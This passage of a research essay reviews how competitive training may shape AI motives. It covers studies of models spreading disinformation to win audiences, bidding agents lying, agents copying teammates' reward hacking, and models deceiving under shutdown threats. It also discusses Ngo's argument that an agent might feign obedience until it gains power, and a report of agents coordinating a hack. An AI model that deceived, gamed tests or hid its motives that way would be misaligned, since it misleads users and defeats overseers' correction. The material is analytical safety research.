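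None of these benchmarks measures whether the models became less honest or more aggressive. The closest result is from Truth and Deception, a game the models had not trained on. Qwen3-4B-Base won 49.6 per cent of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash before self-play and 84.0 per cent afterwards. Liu and colleagues count this as a gain in strategic skill, but it is weak evidence that the model had learned to deceive. A version trained only on noughts and crosses, which has no hidden information, won 79.9 per cent, and the developer's own instruction-trained version won 75.5 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from playing text games competently.

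SPIRAL also had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, such as the one that kept AlphaStar close to human play. Training lasted only 400 steps, which may have limited how far the models drifted, but benchmark scores don't measure whether their behavior changed. The poker-trained models would suit the test proposed earlier, of whether learning to bluff makes a model more likely to hide its mistakes from a user.

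### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) measured harmful behaviour after competitive training. They trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks: writing sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

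For each item, the model wrote two competing messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, each of whom explained their thoughts and chose a message. El and Zou then trained the model with one of two methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the message that the majority preferred and the reasoning that produced it. In text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's thoughts. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

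The trained models beat their original versions in 50.1 to 57.5 per cent of comparisons. GPT-4o then checked the messages for five kinds of harmful behaviour, and the table gives the percentage it flagged. Where two figures appear, the first is for rejection fine-tuning and the second for text feedback.

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.43 / 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 / 2.60 |
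| Populist language in elections | 26.69 | 30.01 / 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 / 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 6.97 / 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 / 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | 1.60 | 1.69 / 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 / 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97 / 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 / 5.53 |

El and Zou counted increases in harmful behaviour in nine of ten cases, each pairing one model with one kind of behaviour. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by up to 28.9 per cent. Qwen's disinformation rose by up to 188.6 per cent, the largest relative increase, from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of posts. Its misrepresentation in sales rose by 57.1 per cent under rejection fine-tuning, from about 9 flagged pitches in 1,024 to about 15.

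The paper's abstract reports a 4.9 per cent gain in votes alongside 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populism, but these figures come from two different models. The gain in votes is from Llama trained with text feedback, which produced 26.2 per cent more disinformation and 8.5 per cent more populism. The abstract's disinformation and populism figures are from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning.

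Some of the behaviours are also milder than their names suggest. The disinformation check flags only messages with numbers or quantitative claims that are missing from the source. It would catch a post that raised a death toll from 78 to 80, as one by Qwen or Llama did, but not a false statement without numbers. The populism check flags charged phrases such as "take back", which need not be false. People who reviewed 20 examples of each behaviour mostly agreed with GPT-4o's judgements, although GPT-4o missed some encouragement of unsafe acts.

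#### Did the harmful behaviour win?

Becoming less truthful may not be what made the models more persuasive. Under rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than half, but its sales pitches beat the original model's only 0.08 percentage points more often than chance. Llama trained with text feedback beat its original 5.93 points more often than chance, yet GPT-4o flagged only 2.6 per cent of its pitches as misrepresentation. Even if all the flagged pitches had won instead of half, they would account for only 1.3 of those points, so most of Llama's advantage must have come from pitches that GPT-4o did not flag.

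Human buyers also preferred that model's pitches, in 520 of 925 choices (56.2 per cent), so the gain in persuasiveness extended to people. Because the buyers saw only the competing descriptions, this result doesn't show that people reward false claims they could check.

The effect of competitive training on harmful behaviour depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biography. The models' average gains in persuading the audience were larger in all three tasks, but harmful behaviour increased much less consistently, in only 13 of 20 combinations of model, training method and behaviour. Misrepresentation and populism still rose, by 18.0 and 19.3 per cent on average. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7 per cent.

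#### How much of this was competition?

The two competing messages came from the same model. Neither responded to the other or could sabotage it, so a message could win only by appealing more to the audience. This is closer to training on approval than to the contests in StarCraft or poker. Many common forms of reinforcement learning for language models also compare several replies from the same model and reinforce the better ones, though nobody calls the replies competitors.

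Eshuijs and colleagues show that models can learn to exploit an audience even when they have no rival. They trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the predicted approval of simulated users. Half of these users rewarded short-sighted advice, such as encouragement to start smoking to stay thin, and cues in the prompts identified them. Some models learned to give harmful advice mainly to these users.

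Larger models did this less when they played a life coach talking to people with continuing problems (the correlation with size was −0.84). They did it more when they played a general chatbot advising people who were considering a harmful act for the first time (+0.81). As life coaches, larger models found harmless ways to earn high approval. Results from two 8-billion-parameter models are therefore a poor guide to larger ones, and even the direction of the difference may depend on the task.

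### Bidding for contracts

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, rivals could respond to each other in at least some versions of the experiment. The researchers wrote 50 scenarios in which two agents bid for a client's contract. Each agent had a private description of its true abilities, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only what the bidders said, and an auditor, who compared their claims with the private descriptions.

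The experiments used six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max-Preview. The models' weights never changed. After a bidding session, an agent reviewed the session and rewrote its own instructions, so anything it learned was stored in its prompt. In the neutral version, nobody told the agent whether to become more honest or more deceptive.

Agents given no instruction about deception won 2 to 10 per cent of single-turn bids before this revision and 20 to 48 per cent afterwards. The share of sessions with at least one falsehood rose much less, from 84–94 per cent to 90–98 per cent. GPT-5's win rate, for example, rose from 6 to 48 per cent, while its deception rate rose only from 94 to 98 per cent.

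Competition between bidders may have rewarded deception, but the agents already lied in at least 84 per cent of single-turn sessions, so the revision did not introduce it. They did come to lie in more of their turns. For GPT-5, the share of turns containing a falsehood rose from 64 to 78 per cent. This could have helped it win, but so could other improvements in its bids.

Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy". To support this, they would need to show that an honest newcomer does worse than the rest in a population of deceivers, but their experiment had no such population. Each agent also revised its instructions only once, which can show the direction of a change but not where repeated changes would lead.

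The agents told to evolve towards honesty don't settle the matter either, because they weren't clearly bidding honestly. Some won often, including Gemini, which won every bid. But in Gemini's and Kimi's sessions the auditor counted an average of 5.3 to 5.4 separate deceptive claims, compared with about 3.7 in the neutral version, although a smaller share of their turns contained any. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as more intense rhetoric, but they define it as a count of falsehoods.

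The agents' reflections provide some evidence of intent, which the strict definition of deception requires. In the neutral version, Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in 80 per cent of turns and Qwen in 60 per cent. Such statements can be unreliable, but a poker program produces nothing comparable.

Lying was also unusually safe in this setting because the client couldn't check claims and bidders had no reputation to lose. The chance of discovery, p in the earlier condition for a profitable lie (g > pf), was close to zero unless an opponent exposed the lie, so almost any gain made lying profitable.

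### Hidden roles and threats

Games with secret identities give a model an explicit reason to deceive. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 four- to eight-player games of a text version of Among Us. Most players are crewmates, who have to finish tasks or identify the impostors. The impostors try to kill crewmates without getting caught. After a player finds a body or calls a meeting, everyone discusses whom to eject.

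Copies of Llama 3.2 played every role, with no training on the game. The impostors won more often than the crew, probably because the rules only require impostors to stay hidden, while the crew has to finish its tasks or agree on whom to eject. Skilful lying explained little of their success. The impostors seldom lied outright and instead gave vague or hedged answers. They became more deceptive under pressure from other players, but this was not reliably linked to winning. Milkowski and Weninger attribute the vagueness to a conflict between the model's training to be factual and the demands of its role. If so, its earlier training still influenced how it played a part that called for lies. Llama 3.2 is also a weak model by current standards and may have lacked the skill to lie well.

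Models do not always deceive when they have a reason to win. *Lying to Win* (2026) compared instructions that attached different stakes to a game. It reports no deception from three models when the instructions contained no threat, and a rate of at most 1.28 per cent when they defined what counted as losing. When the instructions threatened a model with shutdown, the rate rose to 26.72 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42.00 per cent for Qwen-3-235B, but stayed at zero for GPT-4o. These rates are far below those in the bidding experiment before any revision, so the amount of deception depends heavily on the task and on what researchers count as deception.

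### Cheating that spreads between teammates

Models can pick up bad behaviour from one another without competing or being trained. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test.

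Vaid counted 20,111 agents across 17 experiments. In an experiment with teams, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced cheating but did not stop it. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Warnings worked better if they came before the system accepted a cheat. In one experiment without acceptance labels, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one honest teammate's warning and 2 after two warnings.

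These agents were teammates and their weights stayed fixed, so the results are about how agents influence each other, not what training to win selects for. Most were instances of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also tested whether the cheating continued on a second problem. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared (39 against 32 per cent). In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. The tendency to cheat therefore depended largely on what remained in the agent's context. Training could make such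 a tendency more durable, because it changes the weights that every later conversation uses.

### Self-play that makes a model safer

Developers can also choose a contest in which winning requires the behaviour they want. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had one model play both an attacker that tries to get a harmful answer and a defender that tries to respond safely. Some of the attacker's requests are harmless but look suspicious, and the defender loses reward for refusing these because it could otherwise win by refusing everything.

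The researchers also give a theoretical argument for the method. In a simplified version of the game, the defender gets a negative reward for a harmful answer and zero for a refusal. It can always refuse, so its expected reward at a Nash equilibrium is at least zero. If any request led to a harmful answer, the attacker would use that request and the defender's reward would be negative, so at equilibrium no request gets a harmful answer. This guarantee depends on the reward model recognising harm correctly, and training may not reach an equilibrium, so a new attack could still succeed, as happened with KataGo.

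In tests across five models and 14 safety benchmarks, the method nevertheless reduced the success of attacks by up to 95 per cent in models that had already had safety training. The attacker also found more varied attacks when the defender kept learning than when it stayed fixed. The method could also include training on the model's own earlier replies, to preserve its ability to hold an ordinary conversation.

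The same weights learn to attack and to defend, as in hide-and-seek, and the model's instructions specify which role to play. Better refusals show that a zero-sum contest can improve how a model treats users, but not that the model uses its attacking skills only when it plays the attacker.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, used a related method to make honesty advantageous. They trained agents against a monitor that earned reward for exposing the agents' deception, and the agents became less deceptive.

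### Do habits carry over to other tasks?

El and Zou tested each model on new products, candidates or articles, but only within the task it had trained on, so they did not test whether the models' habits had become lasting dispositions. A model that learned to exaggerate in sales pitches might or might not do the same when reporting its own work to a user.

Ying and colleagues took instructions that agents had developed in one bidding scenario and tested them in nine others. Agents guided towards deception did very well, and two of them, Gemini and Qwen, won every new bid. Qwen won 67 per cent with honesty-guided instructions, and agents with no revised instructions won 11 to 22 per cent. Other kinds of work would be a harder test, because all nine scenarios were still bids for a contract and advice such as "claim experience you don't have" would apply equally well to each.

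The best evidence that bad behavior learned in training can spread to other settings comes from reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. According to Eshuijs and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that a model that learned to reward hack in realistic training tasks also behaved worse in safety tests and when working as an agent. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced it in a simple, openly available training environment, averaging results over four or five training runs per setting.

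In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026), models learned to cheat when as few as 1 per cent of the solved problems they were first trained on contained cheating. Later reinforcement learning made the cheating more common and spread it beyond the original kind of task. A habit from the starting data could therefore survive and grow during training for reward, although neither study involved competition.

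How far a habit spreads seems to depend on how the model learned it. *Shallow Beliefs* confirms that "inoculation prompting" reduces emergent misalignment. In this method, the model is told during training that it should or may use the exploit, so it isn't breaking a rule when it does. Removing the exploitable flaws from the training environment also helped. But first training the model on invented documents did not protect it, even though behavioural tests suggested that it had absorbed the belief the documents were meant to teach.

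If the same holds for competition, a model that learns to bluff in poker may carry little deception into other work, because the rules of poker allow bluffing. El and Zou's training would be more worrying, because it reinforced unfaithful messages whenever they won over the audience, even though the models were told to stay faithful to the facts.

Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same sales task, telling one not to exaggerate and the other that exaggeration is part of a game. A third copy could train on randomly chosen pitches, to show the effect of further training without selection for winning. All three would then do work with no audience to win over, such as reporting to a user on a program that had failed its tests. If only the copy that had learned to exaggerate against its instructions hid the failure, the problem would lie more in rewarding a model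 for ignoring instructions than in competition.

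## Whether a general agent trained this way would be a competitor or an assistant

Language models that train on competitive games have already learned from enormous amounts of human text. Nobody has yet built a general agent that gained most of its abilities among rivals in a simulated world, so predictions about such an agent rest on arguments, experiments with much simpler agents, and comparisons with evolution.

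### Ngo's argument

Richard Ngo set out a case for expecting a competitor in *Multi-agent safety* (2020) and summarised it a year later in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*. He supposes that researchers fill a large simulated world with agents, let them compete and cooperate for a very long time, and then give the resulting agents a little extra training for real jobs. He makes three claims about what would follow:

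1. The agents' dealings with one another, more than the reward function, determine what they learn.
2. Some motives, such as gathering resources and building coalitions, help in almost every situation in such a world, so training reinforces them again and again.
3. The short training for a real job will probably not remove these motives, and may teach the agent to hide them.

Ngo's example is an agent that wants to amass resources because doing so reliably helped it succeed in the simulation. Its developers now train it to be a chief executive, a job in which it should not hoard resources for itself. The agent might lose its old motive, or it might work out that it can best satisfy that motive in the long run by feigning obedience until it has more power. It would look like a good chief executive in both cases. Ngo thinks the second outcome is more likely because it takes only one extra inference,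 whereas the first requires removing a goal that very long training has reinforced.

He compares this with human history, in which evolution shaped general skills and drives over a very long time. People now need only a few years to learn jobs that evolution never selected for, and they keep their basic drives while they learn.

According to a better-known argument, instrumental convergence, an agent with almost any goal will find it useful to survive and gain resources. That argument is about what follows from the goals an agent already has, whereas Ngo's is about how an agent comes to have them.

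### Do rivals shape motives or only skills?

To support the first claim, Ngo imagines agents that earn reward for gathering virtual food. To get more of it, they might work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions. The researchers would care about those skills, not the food, and would choose the reward mainly because it made the agents compete and cooperate. Penalising bad behaviour would also be difficult, because it is unclear what would count as bad in simulated tasks that need not resemble anything people want done.

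Hide-and-seek fits this description, since its agents learned to use boxes and ramps without any reward for doing so. But the reward function mattered a great deal in the experiments. OpenAI Five's heroes, for example, cooperated because the designers averaged their rewards. Ngo accepts that the reward function matters, and expects that the easiest way to make AIs cooperate is to let each one's reward depend on the others'. Such agents might still value resources, which are as useful for helping others as for helping oneself.

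The claim also doesn't establish the conclusion, because physics, communication and coalition-building are skills, and an agent can be good at building coalitions without having that as a goal. The conclusion requires evidence that agents keep pursuing what was useful in training after it stops being useful.

### Agents that keep collecting keys

Some evidence comes from experiments on *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than what training rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests. It earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key helped the agent earn more reward.

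The researchers then reversed the ratio. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless and the delay reduced the value of its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

This is similar to moving an agent that seizes food into a world where food is plentiful. Scarcity in training led the agent to hoard, and it kept hoarding after the scarcity ended. The agent had no rivals, so competition isn't necessary for the effect, although rivals are a common cause of scarcity.

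In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in a world with simple enemies. The agent gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In longer test episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields instead of apples, even though shields had never earned it a reward. It still collected more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have, so the effect was partial.

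More varied training solved the problem. Agents that trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost the same as agents that trained on the full 200. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent had to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the error. But a little variety is not always enough. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, agents kept relying on the location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

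These results support Ngo's second claim if training rarely includes cases where pursuing a means does not serve the goal. An agent can then go on pursuing the means as if it were a goal. Ngo picked resources and coalitions because they are useful in almost any situation, so a competitive world would seldom provide such cases by itself. Designers would have to add worlds in which accumulating things is pointless or harmful before the motive formed.

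Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to tell an agent with the wrong goal from one that has simply broken down. They compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. In one, the agent is pursuing some reward function R. In the other, it is a "device" that follows some fixed rule d:

p(agent) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p(device) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the weight given in advance to each reward function or rule. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward and the first number is larger than the second. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that went to the goal's old location was goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for one that got stuck when it started from a new place. The calculation is intractable in large environments and does not naturally fit systems of several agents, so we can't yet use it to determine what goal an agent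 trained by self-play is pursuing.

An agent does not necessarily have a single goal, either. In the coin game, one part of the network chose actions and another predicted reward. The predicted reward was highest when the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made it possible to pass through the wall, the agent did so all 114 times it reached it and kept moving right, away from the spot where its predicted reward was highest.

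### Does the order of training matter?

Ngo's third claim depends on whether the order of training affects an agent's final goals. Macé and colleagues consider both possibilities in their essay on spite.

If the order of training matters a great deal (high path dependence), an agent first acquires a loose set of motives that changes during training. At some point, these settle into a fairly coherent goal, which depends on the motives the agent has at that time. By then the agent understands how its training works, and it scores well in training so that it can pursue the goal later in the real world. Motives it picked up from rivals before the goal formed could become part of it, while later training would change only the agent's behaviour. Ngo's chief executive is an agent of this kind. High path dependence could also help developers, since an agent that spent its early training among partners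 with shared rewards might keep cooperative motives through a later period of competition.

If the order of training doesn't matter (low path dependence), the result depends only on the training objective and on which solutions the network is biased towards. Early competition would have no lasting effect once training had moved on to something else, and Ngo's argument would fail. Competition would still matter if it remained part of the objective, since an agent that adopted that objective as its own could become spiteful. Low path dependence would not guarantee safety, because the network might be biased towards a deceptive solution whatever the order of training.

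Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for a general agent. Language models that learned to cheat from a few early examples cheated more after later training. This might suggest that early habits last, but the later training also rewarded cheating. A cleaner test would be to give two agents the same competitive games and helpfulness training in opposite orders, then compare them in situations new to both.

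Ngo's example also omits a third outcome. A former competitor might learn to behave well as a chief executive but keep its old motive without planning to hide it, and start hoarding again in a situation that resembled the simulation. Its behavior would depend on its situation, like that of the hide-and-seek network, which learned to seal forts in one role and break into them in the other. This agent would be dangerous, but easier to catch than a deliberate deceiver, because it would have no reason to behave better during a test.

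### Training an agent to obey

Ngo's remedy is to shape the agent's motives during the long first stage by rewarding obedience to humans. People, or characters representing them, would give instructions inside the simulation, and agents would receive large rewards for following them and large penalties for refusing. The instructions would often conflict with what the agents already wanted, and some might even ask for things that people would not want in reality, so that following instructions would be the only behaviour consistently rewarded. Ngo uses "obedience" to mean following the spirit of an instruction, which is close to what an assistant does.

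The instructions would have to come clearly and directly from people. Ngo points out that evolution never gave humans a direct desire to spread their genes, and suggests the idea was too abstract for human motivational systems to acquire easily.

In a comment on *Multi-agent safety*, one reader objected that this remedy faces the same problem as the chief executive's training. If agents first learn to want survival and resources, they can then learn that following instructions is a good way to get both. This again requires one extra inference, which is easier to learn than obedience as a new basic motive.

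Ngo replied that training in obedience might start 20 per cent of the way through an agent's development, whereas training for an executive job might start 99 per cent of the way through. Instructions could also oppose the agent's early motives much more directly than an executive's work could. He agreed that the concern remained. His reply works only if an agent's goals are still flexible after the first fifth of its training. An agent can also acquire motives such as wanting food before it understands any instructions.

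Another reader described three ways selection for obedience might go wrong. If a program tells agents to jump and keeps those that stay off the ground longest, they may learn to leap off cliffs. Agents might also obey only because they expect the program to delete them otherwise, and stop once they are outside the simulation. Finally, if all the agents in a group obey a voice from the sky, one of them can imitate it by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". Selection would then favour agents that distrust any instruction not in the exact form they are used to, which might include ordinary human requests.

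In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and trained beside an expert that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following its partner and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe its own reward. A tendency to follow others can therefore generalise as badly as a tendency to hoard. An obedient agent's behaviour outside the simulation would depend heavily on whom it followed there.

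### Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that people who fear power-hungry machines confuse intelligence with a drive that humans owe to natural selection. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and argue that it doesn't supply the goal. In their view, natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems never went through that process, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

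One of their examples is the Asian elephant. Females live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate.

Competitive training weakens this reassurance because it puts AI systems through the kind of process that Zador and LeCun say AI has avoided. DeepMind's capture-the-flag agents were trained in a contest with larger rewards for opposing rivals. The elephants also support the worry, because if animals of the same species fight more or less depending on what they compete for, the contests an agent trains on could matter more than its intelligence.

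### Natural selection and breeding

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects selection to shape AI even without self-play. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that competition among companies and armed forces will produce agents that deceive others and gain power. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions because there are many different models, developers build new ones from old ones, and users adopt some more than others.

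Altruism can evolve too, but Hendrycks's lecture slides on the argument hold that the mechanisms behind it would not protect people:

- **Reciprocity** pays only if the other side has something to offer, and very advanced AIs would gain nothing from returning humans' favours.
- **Kin selection** favours those who share inherited information, and AIs share little with humans.
- **Group selection** favours loyalty within a group, which for AIs might consist only of other AIs.

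Hendrycks defines selfishness by its effects, as behaviour that spreads the agent or its relatives at others' expense, so the argument applies even to an AI without selfish intentions. The point about reciprocity is weaker in the near future, while people still own the computers AIs run on and decide which models to use.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that animal breeding also meets Hendrycks's three conditions. People have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. The result depends on who controls reproduction and what they select for. Humans decide which AI systems to build, copy and release, so Boudry and Friederich think domestication is the better comparison. Commercial competition need not change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer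 because passengers and regulators demand safety.

They stress that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", because people have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that agents that sought dominance and resisted being switched off would be likely to emerge if AIs competed for survival, resources and reproduction over many generations in a truly Darwinian tournament.

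An AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is close to circular, since the AI would already have to be selfish. That is a reasonable reply to Hendrycks, but less so to Ngo, who explains where the selfishness would come from. His agent acquires its motives while competing with rivals in a simulation, before anyone trains it to be helpful.

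The dispute continued in 2026, when *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. The three researchers worry about both. According to a HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research release on the work, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, farmers selected animals for traits that did not affect human control over their reproduction, but AI developers will probably select for cognitive ability, which may erode that control. Boudry responded in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the world is further from such a scenario than the three researchers suggest.

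### Which process does self-play resemble?

Competitive training has something in common with both evolution in the wild and breeding.

| | Evolution in the wild | Breeding of tame animals | Competitive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What passes on | Genes; each animal learns many skills afresh | Genes | In self-play, one network keeps changing; in population-based training, copies inherit the whole trained network |
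| Who selects | No one; some animals leave more offspring | The breeder | A scoring rule that designers wrote, with results that depend on rivals |
| Is survival at stake? | Yes | Yes, at the breeder's choice | In self-play, a loss only changes the network; in population-based training, a copy of a winner can replace a loser |
| Contact with humans | Often little | Constant | Usually none, unless designers add people or models of them |

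A self-play agent is domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's definition, because people control the copying. But the program selects agents for beating rivals, not for serving people, so the process is most like breeding fighting dogs. Boudry and Friederich note that people bred such dogs to attack other animals or strangers, but not their guardians. A self-play agent, however, normally has no guardian during training, so nothing selects for gentleness towards one.

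Training of this kind, however, gives an agent no practice in resisting replacement. An animal can act to avoid death, so selection can reward fear and flight. A capture-the-flag agent could not see that the program was about to overwrite it, and could do nothing to prevent this except play well. Agents would get that practice if they controlled their own copying or had to avoid a simulated death to keep earning reward.

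A motive could also persist only because the network that had it was skilled, as a useless reward weight could in capture the flag. So the comparison with evolution is a better reason to look for competitive motives than to predict exactly which ones will appear.

Assistants built from language models are also an imperfect standard of comparison. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company and Anthropic agents that pressured a software maintainer to accept malware.

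### Breeding altruism and obedience in simulated societies

If the rules of a simulated world shape agents' motives, designers could choose rules that favour better ones. Ngo has explored this idea, starting from biologists' explanations of altruism. Suppose an altruist pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b. Let p be the chance that an altruist's partner is also an altruist, and q the chance that a selfish agent's partner is one. Altruists then average pb − c and selfish agents average qb, so altruism spreads when

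(p − q)b > c

If agents meet at random, p equals q and altruism dies out. If an altruistic act gives the recipient three times what the altruist loses, p must exceed q by more than 1/3 for altruism to survive. Designers could widen the gap by letting agents choose their partners or inspect one another's internal workings, which would make it harder to fake good intentions. They could also make agents cooperate with many kinds of partner, so that altruism extends beyond their own kind.

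Ngo describes these changes as aids to thought and doesn't consider them reliable enough to make an AI safe. Altruistic agents would still find resources useful, and their altruism might not extend to humans, whom they had never met.

A second proposal separates planning from work. A planner receives detailed instructions for a task too complicated for it to do alone. A worker earns the same reward but gets only short commands from the planner. The instructions change even mid-episode, so the worker has to keep listening, and it serves many planners so that it doesn't adapt to just one. Ngo hopes that, for any unwanted goal the worker might acquire, some task will make pursuing that goal less rewarding than following the planner.

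That requires an extremely wide range of tasks. An agent that has to build a tower and one that has to take it down both benefit from tools, allies and control of the site, so even opposite tasks may reinforce the same desire for power. The planner and worker might also invent a private code, as one reader pointed out, and the worker would then learn nothing about obeying commands in English. Even if they used English, the worker might obey only artificial planners. Ngo suggests including people in the training, but expects this to be too expensive for all but a small fraction of it. Agents in Overcooked cooperated better with people after training beside models of human play. Using such models would be cheaper than including people, but the Overcooked agents shared a simple goal with their partners and took no orders.

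Ngo has also suggested using competitive worlds only to start developing general intelligence, then moving agents to safer tasks such as answering questions. This would limit how long they spent among rivals. But if motives learned early in training last, the competitive stage would come when it could do the most harm.

Another approach relies on agents' influence over one another. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) place cooperative "seed" agents in groups that play a repeated team dilemma or try to survive in a simulated landscape. They want cooperation to spread from the seeds so that developers don't have to train every agent. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread between agents in a similar way but largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over. Cooperation that spreads through conversation might be equally short-lived if the seeds influence the group without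 lastingly changing its members.

### The case for learning from experience

Some prominent researchers still want agents to learn mainly by acting rather than by imitating people. David Silver and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued for this in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Each now has a company built on the idea. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, describes Silver's company as an "anti-LLM" developer of reinforcement-learning "superlearners". Kahn lists Wojciech Czarnecki, who worked on the capture-the-flag agents, as a cofounder of Silver's company.

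Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen in 2026 to start Oak Lab. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lab aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that Sutton and cofounder Khurram Javed believe the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating what it knows.

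Oak Lab is skeptical of simulators, so it is unlikely to run the long simulated contest that Ngo imagined. But an agent that learned only from its own actions would lack the examples of helpfulness that language models get from human writing. Any tendency to help would have to come from its rewards and from the people it dealt with.

Continuous learning also changes Ngo's problem, because training would have no final stage after which an agent's motives were fixed. An agent could unlearn a bad habit while working, or acquire one if it had to compete with other companies' agents for customers or computing power.

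Shah and colleagues showed a risk of relying on an agent to correct itself. They had an agent learn continuously in a world where it earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. As it became skilled, it cut down nearly all of them and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave enough standing. When they changed the rules so that trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent still cut them all down, and nothing it learned afterwards could bring them back.
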